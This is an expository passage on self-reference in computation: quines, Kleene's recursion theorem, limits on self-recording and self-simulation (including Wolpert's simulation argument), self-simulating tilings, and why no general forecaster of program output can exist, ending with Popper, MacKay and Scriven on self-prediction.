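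The phrase "the state this machine is in now" would also be true, but it would be as useless to someone in Paris as the label "this map". If that person received the 84 characters in d, they could clear the memory of a similar machine, run the program, and find all 182 characters in memory, including the 84 they received.

The reader in Paris has to know some things that the phrase leaves out. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) make this point in *The View from Within* about physical observers, whose records are part of their own physical states. What an observer can learn from a record depends on how the record came about and which starting states were possible, and the record need not contain this background information. Here the reader has to know Python's rules and trust that the memory was blank and that nobody interfered. If a fault changes one letter of s after the program halts,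 the phrase in d still describes the state in which the program halted, but the machine is no longer in that state.

### Unpacking the phrase inside the machine

The machine could unpack the phrase too, if an operator gave it further instructions to run the program in a separate part of its memory and store the resulting 182 characters under a new name, u. The result would be correct, but it would describe a state the machine had already left. The memory would now hold at least 364 characters, and u would account for at most half of them. Storing a description of the new state would double the total again, and by the length argument, the machine can never store a complete description of its present state.

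Some of Cox's readers saw something similar happen to `r.zip`. Their web browser automatically unpacked each archive it downloaded, then unpacked the one that came out. One reader stopped it after 963 rounds, when it had filled 3.8 megabytes. Each round finished and produced a perfect copy of the archive, but added another file to the disk.

Another idea is to have e do the unpacking before it halts. The program would obtain its text, run that text to find its final state, and write down the result. But the text it runs has the same instructions, so it would start by running another copy, and so on. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes a similar cascade in a machine that has to compute what it does when given its own description. The tape fills up with representations of the machine, each more indirect than the last. A program built this way never halts,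 so it has no final state to describe.

Wolpert's equation leads to the endless string ⟨w, ⟨w, ⟨w, ...⟩⟩⟩, and he remarks that this string could be encoded as a short program. A computer could write down that program quickly and, by running it, eventually reach the millionth symbol, but no computation that halts could produce the whole string.

The phrase in d is also a short program with some words in front, but unpacking it comes to an end. The state it describes contains the 84 characters of the phrase and not a spelled-out description of the state, so there is no nest to write out. If n is the phrase and w is the rest of the state, n doesn't have to equal ⟨w, n⟩. It only has to produce ⟨w, n⟩ when someone unpacks it:

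U(n) = ⟨w, n⟩.

Here U is the procedure that runs the program in the phrase and writes out the state in which it halts. Length does not prevent this equation from holding, because U can turn a short string into a longer one.

### Recording whatever state the system is in

So far we have one state that contains a complete description of itself. A system whose record is only part of its state can't fully record whatever state it is in. That ability would be much more useful, and we might expect it of a self-testing computer or an introspective mind.

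Suppose a system has ten bits, four of which serve as a record of the system's whole state. The system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the record has only 2⁴ = 16 possible values. Whatever rule we use to read the record, literal or implicit, each value can completely describe at most one state. So at most 16 states can contain a correct and complete record of themselves. In the remaining states, of which there are at least 1,008, the record is wrong or incomplete.

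We can reach this limit of 16 by reading each value of the record as "the record is as you see it, and the other six bits are 0". The record is then complete and correct whenever the other six bits are 0. Even if nine of the ten bits belong to the record, it can be right in at most half of the states. In general, a record of b bits in a system of n bits can be right in at most one of every 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ states.

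Giving the system more time doesn't help either. Suppose it examines itself, computes for any length of time, and then records its starting state. There are 1,024 possible starting states and still only 16 values, so at least one value must represent 64 or more states.

Physicists have proved similar results for physical observers. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's development involves chance. In the classical case, according to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the obvious reason is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning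 to anything that can store only a finite amount of information. It adds that two states with the same stored record may develop differently, so the record doesn't always determine what the system will do next.

The counting argument applies only if the record is less than the whole system. Gonda and colleagues also consider an observer whose record is its entire physical state. Such a record distinguishes all of the observer's states, but only in the sense that each state represents itself. Even then, an observer with only partial information about the starting state of its measuring equipment can learn at most half of another object's variables.

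*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* argues that no measuring component of a system has access to enough bits even to count its own degrees of freedom. This limit can't apply to every way a system could have the number, because writing down a number takes far fewer digits than there are things to count. For instance, the 41-character program that prints its own length prints the correct number without measuring anything.

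Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, explains why an observation has to work in every state to count as perfect. An observer that always answered "yes" might be right half the time without looking at anything. By this standard, the phrase in d isn't an observation, because the program would store the same 84 characters even if a fault had left an extra variable in memory, and the phrase would then be incomplete. But the phrase isn't right by luck, because a normal run of the program always ends in the state it describes.

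Aerts also proves that every observer has some properties that it can't observe perfectly in itself. The proof resembles the one about the halting problem and applies to observers of any size. For example, a device with a light that shows "yes" or "no" can't use that light to report whether the light is showing "no", because either answer would be false. Extra memory would solve this particular problem only if the device could give its report somewhere other than the light.

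### Memory that isn't blank

The program in the example has to start with blank memory, but a similar program can start with any data. In Kleene's equation φ_e(x) ≃ φ_p(e, x), let p be the program that, given e and x, writes "the state in which e halts when started on x", with the texts of e and x spelled out. The resulting program e halts for every x and leaves the machine in a state that contains a complete description of that state. This doesn't conflict with the counting argument, because the phrase gets longer as x does. The machine still has no record of every state it could be in, since the phrase describes only the state in which e halts, not the states e passes through on the way or the many it never reaches.

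Suppose x is the result of 1,000 coin tosses, stored as 1,000 bits. No code is likely to shorten them much, so the phrase has to include them. On a tape that can grow, the program has room to copy them into the phrase.

If the memory is fixed at 1,000 bits and the tosses fill it, there is no room for a copy of them, or even for the words around the copy. Even the short phrase in d takes 672 bits at eight bits per character. Compression could free that much space for fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ of the possible sequences of tosses. Otherwise, the machine has to overwrite some of the tosses to write the phrase. It may then be able to describe its new state, but it has lost part of the state it was meant to record.

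## Self-simulation: running a copy of oneself

A program that can obtain its own text can also run it. In Python, we can change the task of the 31-character quine from `print` to `exec`, which runs a text:

```
s='s=%r;exec(s%%s)';exec(s%s)
```

This program assembles its own 29 characters and runs them. The copy does the same, which starts another copy, and none of them ever finishes. (In practice, Python gives up with an error when about a thousand copies are open at once.)

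If p is an interpreter, φ_p(e, x) is whatever e outputs on x, so Kleene's equation φ_e(x) ≃ φ_p(e, x) becomes φ_e(x) ≃ φ_e(x), which is true of every program. Jones notes that the equation therefore places no restriction on e, but that the program constructed in the theorem's proof loops forever.

The factorial program also ran copies of itself, but it halted because each copy received a smaller number than the one before, and the copy that received 0 didn't start another. A program that runs its own text on the same input has no such stopping point, because each copy does exactly what the original did, including starting another copy.

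### Counting the steps

No halting run can contain a full simulation of itself. Suppose a run halts after T steps and includes a step-by-step simulation of the whole run. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps, and obtaining the program's text takes at least one more. The run therefore has at least T + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it has T.

A faster interpreter doesn't let a program's simulation of itself catch up with the program. Even if the interpreter needs only one step for each step it simulates, the simulation starts late and stays behind. A program can sometimes skip a predictable stretch of its run, such as a loop that counts to a million, by working out the state in which the loop ends, but then it hasn't computed the states in between.

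The quine escapes the regress because the letter `p` in its stored string represents itself. If a run could likewise count as its own simulation, every machine would simulate itself just by running, and we would learn nothing from the simulation.

If a program keeps running its own text, the regress is real but unfolds in time, so the nest of copies is finite at every moment and never complete. Suppose the interpreter takes ten steps to simulate one, and copying the text takes no time. After a million steps, the first copy has completed 100,000 steps, the copy inside it 10,000, and so on down to the sixth copy, which has completed one. Running ten times as long adds one more copy.

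A halting program can still simulate the beginning of its own run. For example, it can obtain its own source code, simulate 1,000 steps of it and stop. If the interpreter takes ten steps to simulate each step, the whole run takes more than 10,000 steps, so the simulation covers less than a tenth of it.

### Languages whose programs always halt

A program needs an interpreter to run its own text, but not to obtain it. Kleene's proof works even in TINY, which has no loops, and in richer languages that can't interpret themselves.

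One example is a language for the primitive recursive functions, in which a program fixes the length of every loop before entering it, so all programs halt. The routine s, which fixes an input by adding an assignment to a program, has to go through the value's text once to write it as a quotation. It therefore needs a loop as long as the text, which the language allows. The program d runs s and then carries out the instructions of p, which is also allowed. So for every two-input program p there is a program e in the same language such that, for every y,

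φ_e(y) = φ_p(e, y).

We can use an ordinary equals sign because both sides always have a value. Programs in this language can print their own text, count its symbols or recognise it.

A diagonal argument has already shown that such a language can't contain its own interpreter. The recursion theorem also proves this. If there were an interpreter U, some program e could run U on its own text and input and add 1 to the result:

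φ_e(y) = U(e, y) + 1 = φ_e(y) + 1.

This is impossible, because φ_e(y) always has a value here. The same construction in Python gives a program that runs itself and would add 1 to the result, but it never gets a result.

Rogers's version of the theorem fails in this language because every program halts, so adding 1 to a program's output always changes its behaviour. Kleene's version still holds because its proof only requires editing program texts.

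Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, proves a similar limit for programs that answer only 0 or 1, showing that no computable procedure that always halts can evaluate every such program that always halts. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) shows that if a language has an operation for duplicating its input, an interpreter for it written in the same language can't always halt. The contradiction needs two copies of one text, one to run and one to use as data. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the simple language FOR as an example of a language that can't interpret itself.

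Some languages with strict types, which are rules about what kinds of data a program may combine, are exceptions. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) reports that Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built a self-interpreter for the language Fω, although every program in Fω halts. The type rules reject the program that would apply the interpreter to itself in the way the contradiction requires. Kleene's proof depends on a similar step, in which a program receives its own text as input, so a language whose programs all halt can't allow everything the two arguments use.

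In a language with only fixed-length loops, you can write an interpreter for that language with a time limit. Given a program text, an input and a number t, it runs the program on that input for at most t steps. A program can use this interpreter on its own text, but by the step-count argument the simulated run will never reach the end. No program in the language can calculate a large enough t for every program and input, because that would give a full interpreter, which we have just seen is impossible.

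### A computer that simulates its own universe

Wolpert uses a time limit of this kind to show that a computer could simulate the universe it belongs to, including itself. His subject is the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we and our surroundings are a program running on someone's computer, and he asks whether that computer could be our own. He first circulated the argument in 2024 and revised it in March 2026.

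As before, n stands for the contents of the computer's memory and w for the state of its environment, which is everything else, including anyone operating the computer. Time passes in steps, and nothing happens by chance. A function g gives the state of both after t steps:

g(t, w₀, n₀) = (wₜ, nₜ).

One universe simulates another if, for every starting state of the second universe and every number of steps t, the first can be set up so that its computer eventually halts with a description of the second universe's state after t steps. This description must then stay in the computer's memory.

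The argument needs two assumptions about the universe:

- A Turing machine can compute g. Wolpert calls this the physical Church–Turing thesis.
- The universe's computer can run any program that a Turing machine can run. Wolpert calls this the reverse thesis.

For self-simulation, he strengthens the second assumption by requiring that the computer can start with only the program in its memory and read its data from the environment. He does not claim that our universe satisfies any of these assumptions, and notes that cosmological facts might rule out the second.

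A universe that satisfies the second assumption can simulate any universe that satisfies the first, because its computer can run a program for the other universe's g. Self-simulation is harder because, to describe its own universe after t steps, the computer must start from a description of its own memory, which contains the program we are trying to write.

The recursion theorem solves this problem. Fix t, and let p be the program that takes a text n and a state w and computes g(t, w, n). This is the state, after t steps, of a universe whose environment starts in state w and whose computer starts with program n. There is then a program n* such that, for every w,

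φ_n*(w) = g(t, w, n*).

When the computer runs n*, it reads the state of the environment and computes what state the universe will be in, or was in, t steps after the computer started with n*. It always halts because g always has a value. Wolpert calls this the self-simulation lemma. The same n* works for every starting state of the environment, but a different t needs a different program because t is written into the program.

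Wolpert gives the example of a laptop. Its owner loads n* and a complete description of everything outside the laptop, including the owner, and then isolates the laptop. The laptop eventually halts with a description of the owner, the rest of the environment and itself at the chosen moment.

### Why the result comes late

The word "was" turns out to be the right one. Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes after the moment it describes. Suppose instead that it finished by step t. It then leaves its result alone, so the result is still in its memory at step t. The result describes the whole universe at step t, which gives

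nₜ = ⟨wₜ, nₜ⟩,

where the brackets again stand for a single string that encodes both states. The length argument has already ruled this out.

This proof requires a code in which the string for a pair is always longer than the string for its second member. Wolpert explicitly assumes only that it is never shorter. This assumption is slightly too weak, because a code could represent a blank environment and a blank memory by a blank string. A blank memory would then immediately describe that universe. Putting a separating mark between the two parts of every pair repairs the proof.

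So the laptop can use this method only to recover a state it has already passed through, not to forecast a future one. This agrees with the step count, since a run that halts after more than t steps can include a simulation of its own first t steps.

The delay also makes the number of copies finite, although Wolpert writes of an infinite regress of copies of you inside nested computers. When the simulation stops at step t, the simulated laptop hasn't finished its work, so any simulation it is running has reached an earlier step, and the simulation inside that one has reached a still earlier step. Whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so the nesting ends. If t is small, the simulation may end while the simulated laptop is still copying its own text, in which case there is only one copy.

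Wolpert also uses the lemma against the argument that, in nested simulations, each level must have less computing power than the one above, until the lowest is too weak to simulate anything. He is right that every level can contain the same kind of computer running the same program. But the computers at lower levels have fewer steps in which to run it, so any simulation that halts has a lowest level.

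### A memory that can grow

The computer in Wolpert's proof can add memory as needed. It must be able to because its final output describes everything that was in its memory at step t, along with the whole environment. A laptop with a fixed memory that was already full at step t would have no room to write out that description in full.

The environment, by contrast, has only finitely many possible states and can't grow. Wolpert sketches how part of our universe might fit the framework: take a region with infinitely many independent ways of varying and give the computer an unlimited share of them. This is very different from a laptop on a desk in a large world. Any spare memory chips the laptop's owner keeps on a shelf must also count as part of the computer from the beginning, because installing them would otherwise change the environment that the laptop is simulating.

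### Computers that cheat

Wolpert's definition of simulation is so broad that some computers satisfy it trivially. In one of his examples, the computer's memory stays blank until step t, and the computer then copies the state of the environment into it. Since the memory was blank at step t, this copy is a complete record of that moment. We can exclude such cases by cutting the computer off from its environment soon after the start.

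Another example works even when the computer is cut off. The computer stores w₀, the starting state of the environment, and then does nothing but count to t. If t is 100, the tape at step 100 contains the number 100, the state w₀ and a counter that reads 100. The computer leaves these in place and records its own internal condition at step 100, which is easy to know in advance because it was only counting. Finally, it calculates w₁₀₀ from a copy of w₀ and writes the result at the end. The tape now describes the whole universe at step 100.

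This computer doesn't have to compute what was on its tape, because the old contents are still there. They represent themselves, like the letter `p` in the quine's stored string. The computer also doesn't need the recursion theorem, just as `print(8)` prints its own length without using its own text.

Wolpert calls this a milder kind of cheating, and then removes the idle counting. In the new version, the computer describes the universe at one moment, then at a later one, and so on. Write w₁ and w₂ for the environment's states at moments t₁ and t₂, and r₁ and r₂ for the computer's internal conditions:

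| Moment | Contents of the tape | What the tape describes |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | w₀ | The environment at the start |
| t₂ | w₀, r₁, w₁ | The whole universe at t₁ |
| t₃ | w₀, r₁, w₁, r₂, w₂ | The whole universe at t₂ |

The tape at t₂ consists of the contents of the tape at t₁, followed by the state of the rest of the universe at t₁. The tape at t₃ extends the tape at t₂ in the same way. The computer can continue forever, always one entry behind. A machine that stores a separate description of its whole state has to double its memory every time. This computer uses the old tape as its own record, so each round adds only one environment and one internal condition. The records have gaps, because the tape also holds rough work between t₁ and t₂, and the computer never records those states.

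### Are there two of us?

Wolpert concludes that a self-simulating universe contains two identical instances of us, one in the environment and one in the computer. He holds that we could not determine by any test which one we are, and that it is meaningless to ask which is "really" us.

Suppose an operator starts the computer at noon to work out the state of the universe at one o'clock, and it finishes at ten in the evening. The simulated history runs only from noon to one. By Wolpert's own result about the delay, the computer is still working at one o'clock, so nobody in the simulated history ever sees it finish. An operator who reads the result at ten therefore can't be the simulated operator in that run, but could still be part of some other, longer simulation. Wolpert's claim is strongest for the hour before one o'clock, when the two histories match exactly. Even then, the simulation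 runs behind, so the two operators needn't be in the same state at the same time.

There may be no second operator. Wolpert's definition requires only that the computer end with the right description. If it can calculate the state at one o'clock by a shortcut, it satisfies the definition without going through the states in between, and no simulated person lives through the hour. If it does go through them, we still have to ask whether a simulated person is a person. Wolpert's framework doesn't distinguish between real and simulated universes. This is reasonable for a mathematical paper, but it means that the equal standing of the two instances is an assumption and doesn't follow from the recursion theorem.

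One of Wolpert's own examples makes the assumption harder to accept. Some forms of encryption let a computer work on data without decrypting it. We could run an encrypted simulation of ourselves and then lose the key. The computer would hold an accurate simulation that we couldn't distinguish from random noise without an enormous amount of computation. On Wolpert's view, the computer would still contain a second instance of us.

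### Tiles that simulate themselves

Self-simulation also occurs in tilings, which involve no computer or clock. The tiles are squares with coloured sides, and there are finitely many types, with an unlimited supply of each. They must cover the plane without being rotated, and touching sides must have the same colour. In 1966, Robert Berger published a set of tiles that can cover the plane, but only in patterns that never repeat exactly.

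*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (Durand, Romashchenko and Shen, 2009) constructs such a set using the proof of Kleene's theorem. The tiles form square blocks, N tiles on a side, and each block behaves exactly like a single tile of the same set. The blocks therefore form larger blocks, N² tiles on a side, which form blocks N³ tiles on a side, and so on.

A set of this kind can't produce a repeating pattern. Every tiling divides into blocks in only one way, so a shift that leaves the pattern unchanged must move blocks onto blocks. If N is 1,000, the shift in each direction must be a multiple of 1,000. The blocks behave like tiles, so by the same reasoning it must also be a multiple of 1,000,000, then of 1,000,000,000, and so on. Only a shift of zero meets all these conditions.

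For self-simulation, Durand and colleagues require that there be only one way to divide a tiling into blocks. This rules out a single white tile. Its blocks fit together just as the tiles do, but we could draw the boundaries between them anywhere.

Their construction has four main ingredients:

1. The colours on each tile's sides include its row and column within its block. Matching the colours forces the tiles to form a grid of blocks.
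2. Some tiles along each side of a block carry an extra binary digit. Together these digits spell out the colour that the block shows to its neighbour.
3. Lines of tiles act as wires and carry the four colours to an area in the middle of the block.
4. The tiles in this area show the run of a Turing machine, with each row giving the contents of its tape one step after the row below. The machine is an interpreter, and its program checks that the four colours belong to some tile in the set. If they don't, the tiles can't complete the block.

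The fourth ingredient works because we can check a record of a Turing machine's run a few squares at a time. The symbol on a square depends only on that square and its neighbours one step earlier, so the tiles' colours can enforce the machine's rules.

The program itself causes the difficulty, because it has to check its own text. That text appears in the bottom row of the area, one digit to a tile, and those tiles belong to the set too, so the program must check that a block simulating one of them shows the correct digit. Durand and Romashchenko (2019), in *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type*, explain how to write this check without knowing the text in advance. If the block simulates the tile in column j, the program has the machine read the digit in column j of its own tape.

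Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2010) compare this with the BASIC program `10 LIST` in a shorter account, *Fixed point theorem and aperiodic tilings*, and admit that it "looks like cheating". But the interpreter's tape has to contain the program in any case, and here the tiles ensure that it does. The construction borrows the method of Kleene's proof, but his theorem alone would not be enough because it covers only what programs output, not how coloured squares fit together.

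The program fits inside a block because it describes the tile set implicitly. A list of all the tiles, roughly N² of them, would not fit along a block's side. When N is a million, a row and a column number together take only about 40 binary digits, and a colour needs just a few more. The number of steps in the check depends on the number of digits. Durand and Romashchenko allow the check an area with sides of (log N)³ tiles, which fits easily in a block when N is large enough. When N is a million, each side of this area is about 8,000 tiles, less than a hundredth of the block's side.

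The step count doesn't rule out this kind of self-simulation, because no run includes a simulation of itself among its own steps. Each run only checks four colours and halts. A larger block does the same check on a larger scale, and every square in the record of its run is a smaller block with a complete run of its own.

Royce's maps get smaller until there are too few atoms to make another, whereas the blocks get larger, starting from single tiles that contain no smaller ones. The finite set of tiles fixes the rules for blocks of every size. A square patch N³ tiles on a side has room for three sizes of block, and only an infinite plane has room for them all.

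The patterns at different scales need not match. Durand and colleagues describe a version in which every tile carries an additional digit, 0 or 1, that can't be determined from the colours on its sides. Every block of tiles then carries its own digit, and so does every block of blocks, but the digits at one scale are independent of those at another. The blocks reproduce the set of tiles and the rules for fitting them together, but not the particular arrangement of tiles in the plane.

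Other constructions give much smaller sets. Nicolas Ollinger's has only 104 tiles, whereas the one based on Kleene's proof has an enormous number. However, with the Kleene-based construction, we can give the blocks extra tasks by changing the program. Until recently, each new task meant reworking much of the construction. *Pimp my fixpoint* (Callard, Guillon and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that covers many of these cases and extends to three or more dimensions. It even allows some blocks to be only two tiles wide. Such a block has no room for a computation, so smaller blocks inside it do the computing.

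## Self-prediction: stating one's own output in advance

A program that simulates itself always gets the result late, because the simulation has to go through the steps it describes. A forecast can skip them. We know that the little counter will show 0 again after 1,000 presses without pressing the button once. A program can also forecast its own output correctly:

```
print(7);print(7)
```

If a program prints 7 twice, we can read the first 7 as a correct forecast of the second. Such a forecast is easy to make, since the program just states a number and then prints it. A general forecaster would be much more useful. It would take the text of any program, always halt, and correctly state what that program will output. The recursion theorem shows that no such forecaster exists.

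### A program that defeats its forecaster

Suppose F is a program that takes any program text and always halts with a forecast of that program's output. By the recursion theorem, some program e runs F on e's own text, then outputs 1 if the forecast is 0 and outputs 0 if the forecast is anything else. So F is wrong about e, whatever method F uses.

F fails even though e has an output to forecast and F has time to forecast it. F always halts, so e halts too, and e runs F to the end before outputting anything.

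For an example, take a very bad forecaster that outputs 0 for any text with an even number of characters and 1 for any other text. It happens to be right about `print(0)`, which has eight characters, and wrong about `print(1)`. The quine recipe gives a program that this forecaster is certain to get wrong:

```
s='s=%r;print(1-len(s%%s)%%2)';print(1-len(s%s)%2)
```

In Python, `%2` after a number gives the remainder on division by 2, so `len(s%s)%2` is the forecast. Subtracting the forecast from 1 swaps 0 and 1. The program has 50 characters, so the forecast is 0 and the program prints 1. A better forecaster might need a million lines of code, but it could still take the place of `len(s%s)%2`.

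One might expect a program that has its complete text to be especially good at predicting itself. Here the complete text is what makes the prediction fail. Suppose we change the program so that it drops the last character of its self-copy:

```
s='s=%r;print(1-len((s%%s)[:-1])%%2)';print(1-len((s%s)[:-1])%2)
```

This program has 64 characters, but it applies the forecaster to a text of only 63. The result is 1, so the program prints 0. The forecaster also outputs 0 for the real 64-character text, so this time its forecast is correct. A program with a faulty copy of its own text contradicts the forecast for a different program, so the forecast for the program itself may still be correct.

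We could repair the bad forecaster by adding an exception for the 50-character program. It would then be right about that program, because the program still contains the old forecaster. But applying the recipe to the repaired forecaster produces a longer program that the repaired forecaster gets wrong. Every forecaster fails on some program, but for any program that halts, some forecaster is right about it. Even a forecaster that outputs 1 for every text is right about the 50-character program.

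The proof also requires F to halt on every text. If F is an interpreter, it never gives a wrong forecast, but e keeps starting copies of itself, so F never produces a forecast for e and e never produces an output.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

The same method shows that no program can decide whether programs halt. Suppose H always halts and correctly decides this for every program text. By the recursion theorem, there is a program P that runs H on P's own text, then loops for ever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". H is therefore wrong about P, which contradicts the assumption. Unlike the program in the usual proof, P doesn't need to be given its own text as input because it can obtain the text itself.

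This also follows from the result about forecasters. If H existed, we could build a general forecaster. It would use H to check whether a program halts. If the program does, the forecaster would run it and report its output. If not, it would report that there won't be any.

The same method proves Rice's theorem about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour. Let a be a program that has such a property and b one that doesn't, and suppose D decides which programs have it. Some program e runs D on its own text, then behaves like b if D outputs "yes" and like a if D outputs "no". Since the property depends only on behaviour, D is wrong about e in both cases.

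The proof doesn't apply to properties of the text, such as having fewer than 100 characters, because behaving like a short program doesn't make e short. Being a quine depends on both text and behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it either. For example, the 31-character quine and the 40-character program that prints it have the same output, but only the first prints its own text. The recursion theorem does show that no program can always tell whether a given program is a quine. If one could, we could write a program that runs it on its own text and makes the answer wrong, by printing nothing if the answer is "quine" and printing its own text otherwise.

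Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always halts and is right about every program, so programmers can still check a great deal in practice. A checker may reject some correct programs in order to catch all the faulty ones, or it may require a proof with each program.

Svozil proved that a system able to run any program can represent a complete theory of itself, but concludes that such a theory is "no entitlement to omniscience" because of the halting problem. This is right if omniscience means being able to answer every question about what programs will do, but it doesn't rule out a system predicting its own output. For example, Svozil's program n₀ outputs its own number, and anyone who knows this can predict its output exactly.

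### A machine with two lamps

The program e has to work out the forecast for itself. We can get the same result more simply by giving the forecast to a machine. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a forecast of which one will flash, and the other one flashes. There are only four ways to wire such a machine so that the forecast settles which lamp lights:

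| Wiring | Result of forecasting red | Result of forecasting green | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the forecast | Red | Green | Both |
| Defy the forecast | Green | Red | Neither |
| Always light red | Red | Red | Only red |
| Always light green | Green | Green | Only green |

A forecast comes true if it is a fixed point of the machine's reaction, meaning that the machine responds to the forecast by lighting the lamp it names. The obeying machine has two fixed points and the defying machine has none. A forecaster can always be right about the obeying machine without knowing anything else about it, because the forecast works as an instruction.

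The defying machine makes false only the prediction entered into it. If you see someone enter "red", you can correctly predict that the green lamp will light, as long as nobody enters your prediction instead.

Defiant reactions are also in the minority if we count every possible reaction equally. Only one of the four wirings has no fixed point. With ten lamps, about 35% of the possible reactions have none, and the proportion never exceeds about 37% however many lamps there are. A forecaster who knows how the machine reacts can therefore often find a forecast that will still be correct after the machine reacts to it.

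The economist Herbert Simon showed how to forecast an election correctly even when publishing the forecast changes how people vote. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a fifth of the forecast share. A pollster who publishes 55% will be right, because 66 − 11 = 55. A correct forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objects that votes can change suddenly when a forecast crosses 50%. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but supporters making up 4% of the electorate would switch sides if a forecast put the candidate above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then results in a vote of 48%, and any other forecast results in 52%, so no published forecast can be right. If only 1% would switch, the pollster could correctly publish 51%.

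### Why one construction gives both results

The recursion theorem lets programs use their own texts, and the proof against forecasters relies on this to derive a contradiction. One fixed-point theorem explains both. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere 2006, a reprint of a 1969 paper with a new commentary) shows that arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski are cases of it. Lawvere stated the theorem in category theory, an abstract language for structures and the maps between them. Noson Yanofsky restated it for ordinary sets and functions in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.

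Imagine a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. Each entry is the lamp that the program lights when given that text. Here is a made-up corner of the table, with an extra row at the bottom:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **Red** | Green | Green |
| Program 2 | Red | **Red** | Green |
| Program 3 | Green | Red | **Green** |
| Reversed diagonal | Green | Green | Red |

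To make the bottom row, we take the bold entries on the diagonal, where each program receives its own text, and swap red and green. The result differs from row 1 in column 1, from row 2 in column 2, and so on. So it isn't the row of any program in the table, however long the table is. Yanofsky writes the rule as

g(t) = α(f(t, t)),

where f(t, t) is the diagonal entry for t, α is the reaction (here, swapping the lamps), and g is the new row.

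Suppose that g is a row of the table, say row k. Then the entry f(k, k) must equal g(k), which is α(f(k, k)), so f(k, k) is a fixed point of α. If the reaction α has no fixed point, the table can't include g. Bauer (2019), in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, gives a one-line version of this result. If the members of a set A are enough to list every function from A to B, then every function from B to B has a fixed point.

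If a general forecaster existed, we could use it to write a program for the bottom row, so that row would be in the table. Swapping two lamps would then need to have a fixed point. It has none, so the forecaster can't exist. This is the usual diagonal argument, which Lawvere describes as just the contrapositive of the theorem.

For self-description, we start from a row that does exist. Let the entries be program texts instead of lamps, and count two texts as equal if they behave alike. Let the reaction turn each text into a program that prints that text, as when we derived a quine from Rogers's version of the recursion theorem. A program can carry out this reaction on the diagonal, so the new row is in the table and the reaction must have a fixed point, which is the quine. (Some programs never halt on their own texts, which leaves blanks on the diagonal. We fill each blank with a text containing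 instructions for the unfinished computation, which we can write without waiting for a result.)

Blanks also explain why interpreters exist although general forecasters don't. If some programs may never light a lamp, an entry can be red, green or blank. A program that waits for a forecast before lighting the other lamp stays blank if the forecast never comes. This rule swaps red and green but leaves blank unchanged, so blank is a fixed point. A program written to run an interpreter on its own text and then light the other lamp therefore runs for ever.

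According to nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, the theorem has many negative applications but also some positive ones. In the untyped lambda calculus, a notation in which every expression can act as a function on any other, it gives a single expression that finds a fixed point of any function. Yanofsky concludes from the negative cases that "there really are no paradoxes", only limitations. He also observes that the entries we change needn't lie on the diagonal, as long as we change at least one in every row. He therefore asks, without answering, whether self-reference really matters here. A program can defeat a forecaster without self-reference by contradicting the forecast about a different text each time, but the recursion theorem makes the proof very short.

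### Popper and MacKay on predicting oneself

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Laplace used it to illustrate determinism, the view that the laws and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. Philosophers have since asked what would happen if the intelligence were part of the universe and had to reveal its predictions.

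Popper argued in a 1950 paper, and again in his 1982 book against determinism, that no physical predictor can completely predict its own future. One of his arguments is that a predictor would have to describe its own describing, like a man whose plan of a room has to include the plan. Another uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In that argument, a computer has to predict whether it will be able to answer a question at a later time about the consistency of the information it holds then.

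The argument from Gödel is weak because we can build a predictor that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and it can easily predict that it will do so. The argument about description is stronger, and agrees with our findings about recording one's whole state and simulating one's whole run. It counts against what Popper called "scientific" determinism, which requires that someone inside the world could in principle predict any event. But the laws might fix every event even if nobody inside the world could predict them all. Popper also rejected the view that the laws fix every event, but he discussed it separately as a metaphysical doctrine.

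The British brain researcher Donald MacKay asked whether people could believe predictions about their own choices. Suppose a scientist has an accurate description of your brain just before you make a choice. If you believe the description, your brain changes, so the description may no longer be accurate. From 1960 onwards, MacKay argued that a choice is therefore "logically indeterminate" for the person making it, even if the brain works like a machine.

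MacKay's argument shows that you may be unable to correctly accept a description of yourself that is correct for an observer. It doesn't show that your choice is undetermined, since the observer can keep the description secret and be right. It also doesn't rule out predictions that remain true when you believe them, as "you will eat breakfast tomorrow" probably does.

### Scriven's chooser

Scriven saw that someone can defy a prediction without hearing it. He imagines a chooser who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option to take. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and has enough time and computing power to work out what it implies. If it implies that the chooser will turn left, the chooser turns right, which makes the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the information must either contain an error or imply no prediction.

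The program e does the same thing by obtaining its own text, running F to get the forecast, and outputting something else. Scriven pointed out that it would be simple to program a computer to behave like his chooser. He also compared his result with Gödel's, because more information makes new predictions possible but leaves others impossible. Repairing a forecaster likewise leaves other programs that defeat it.

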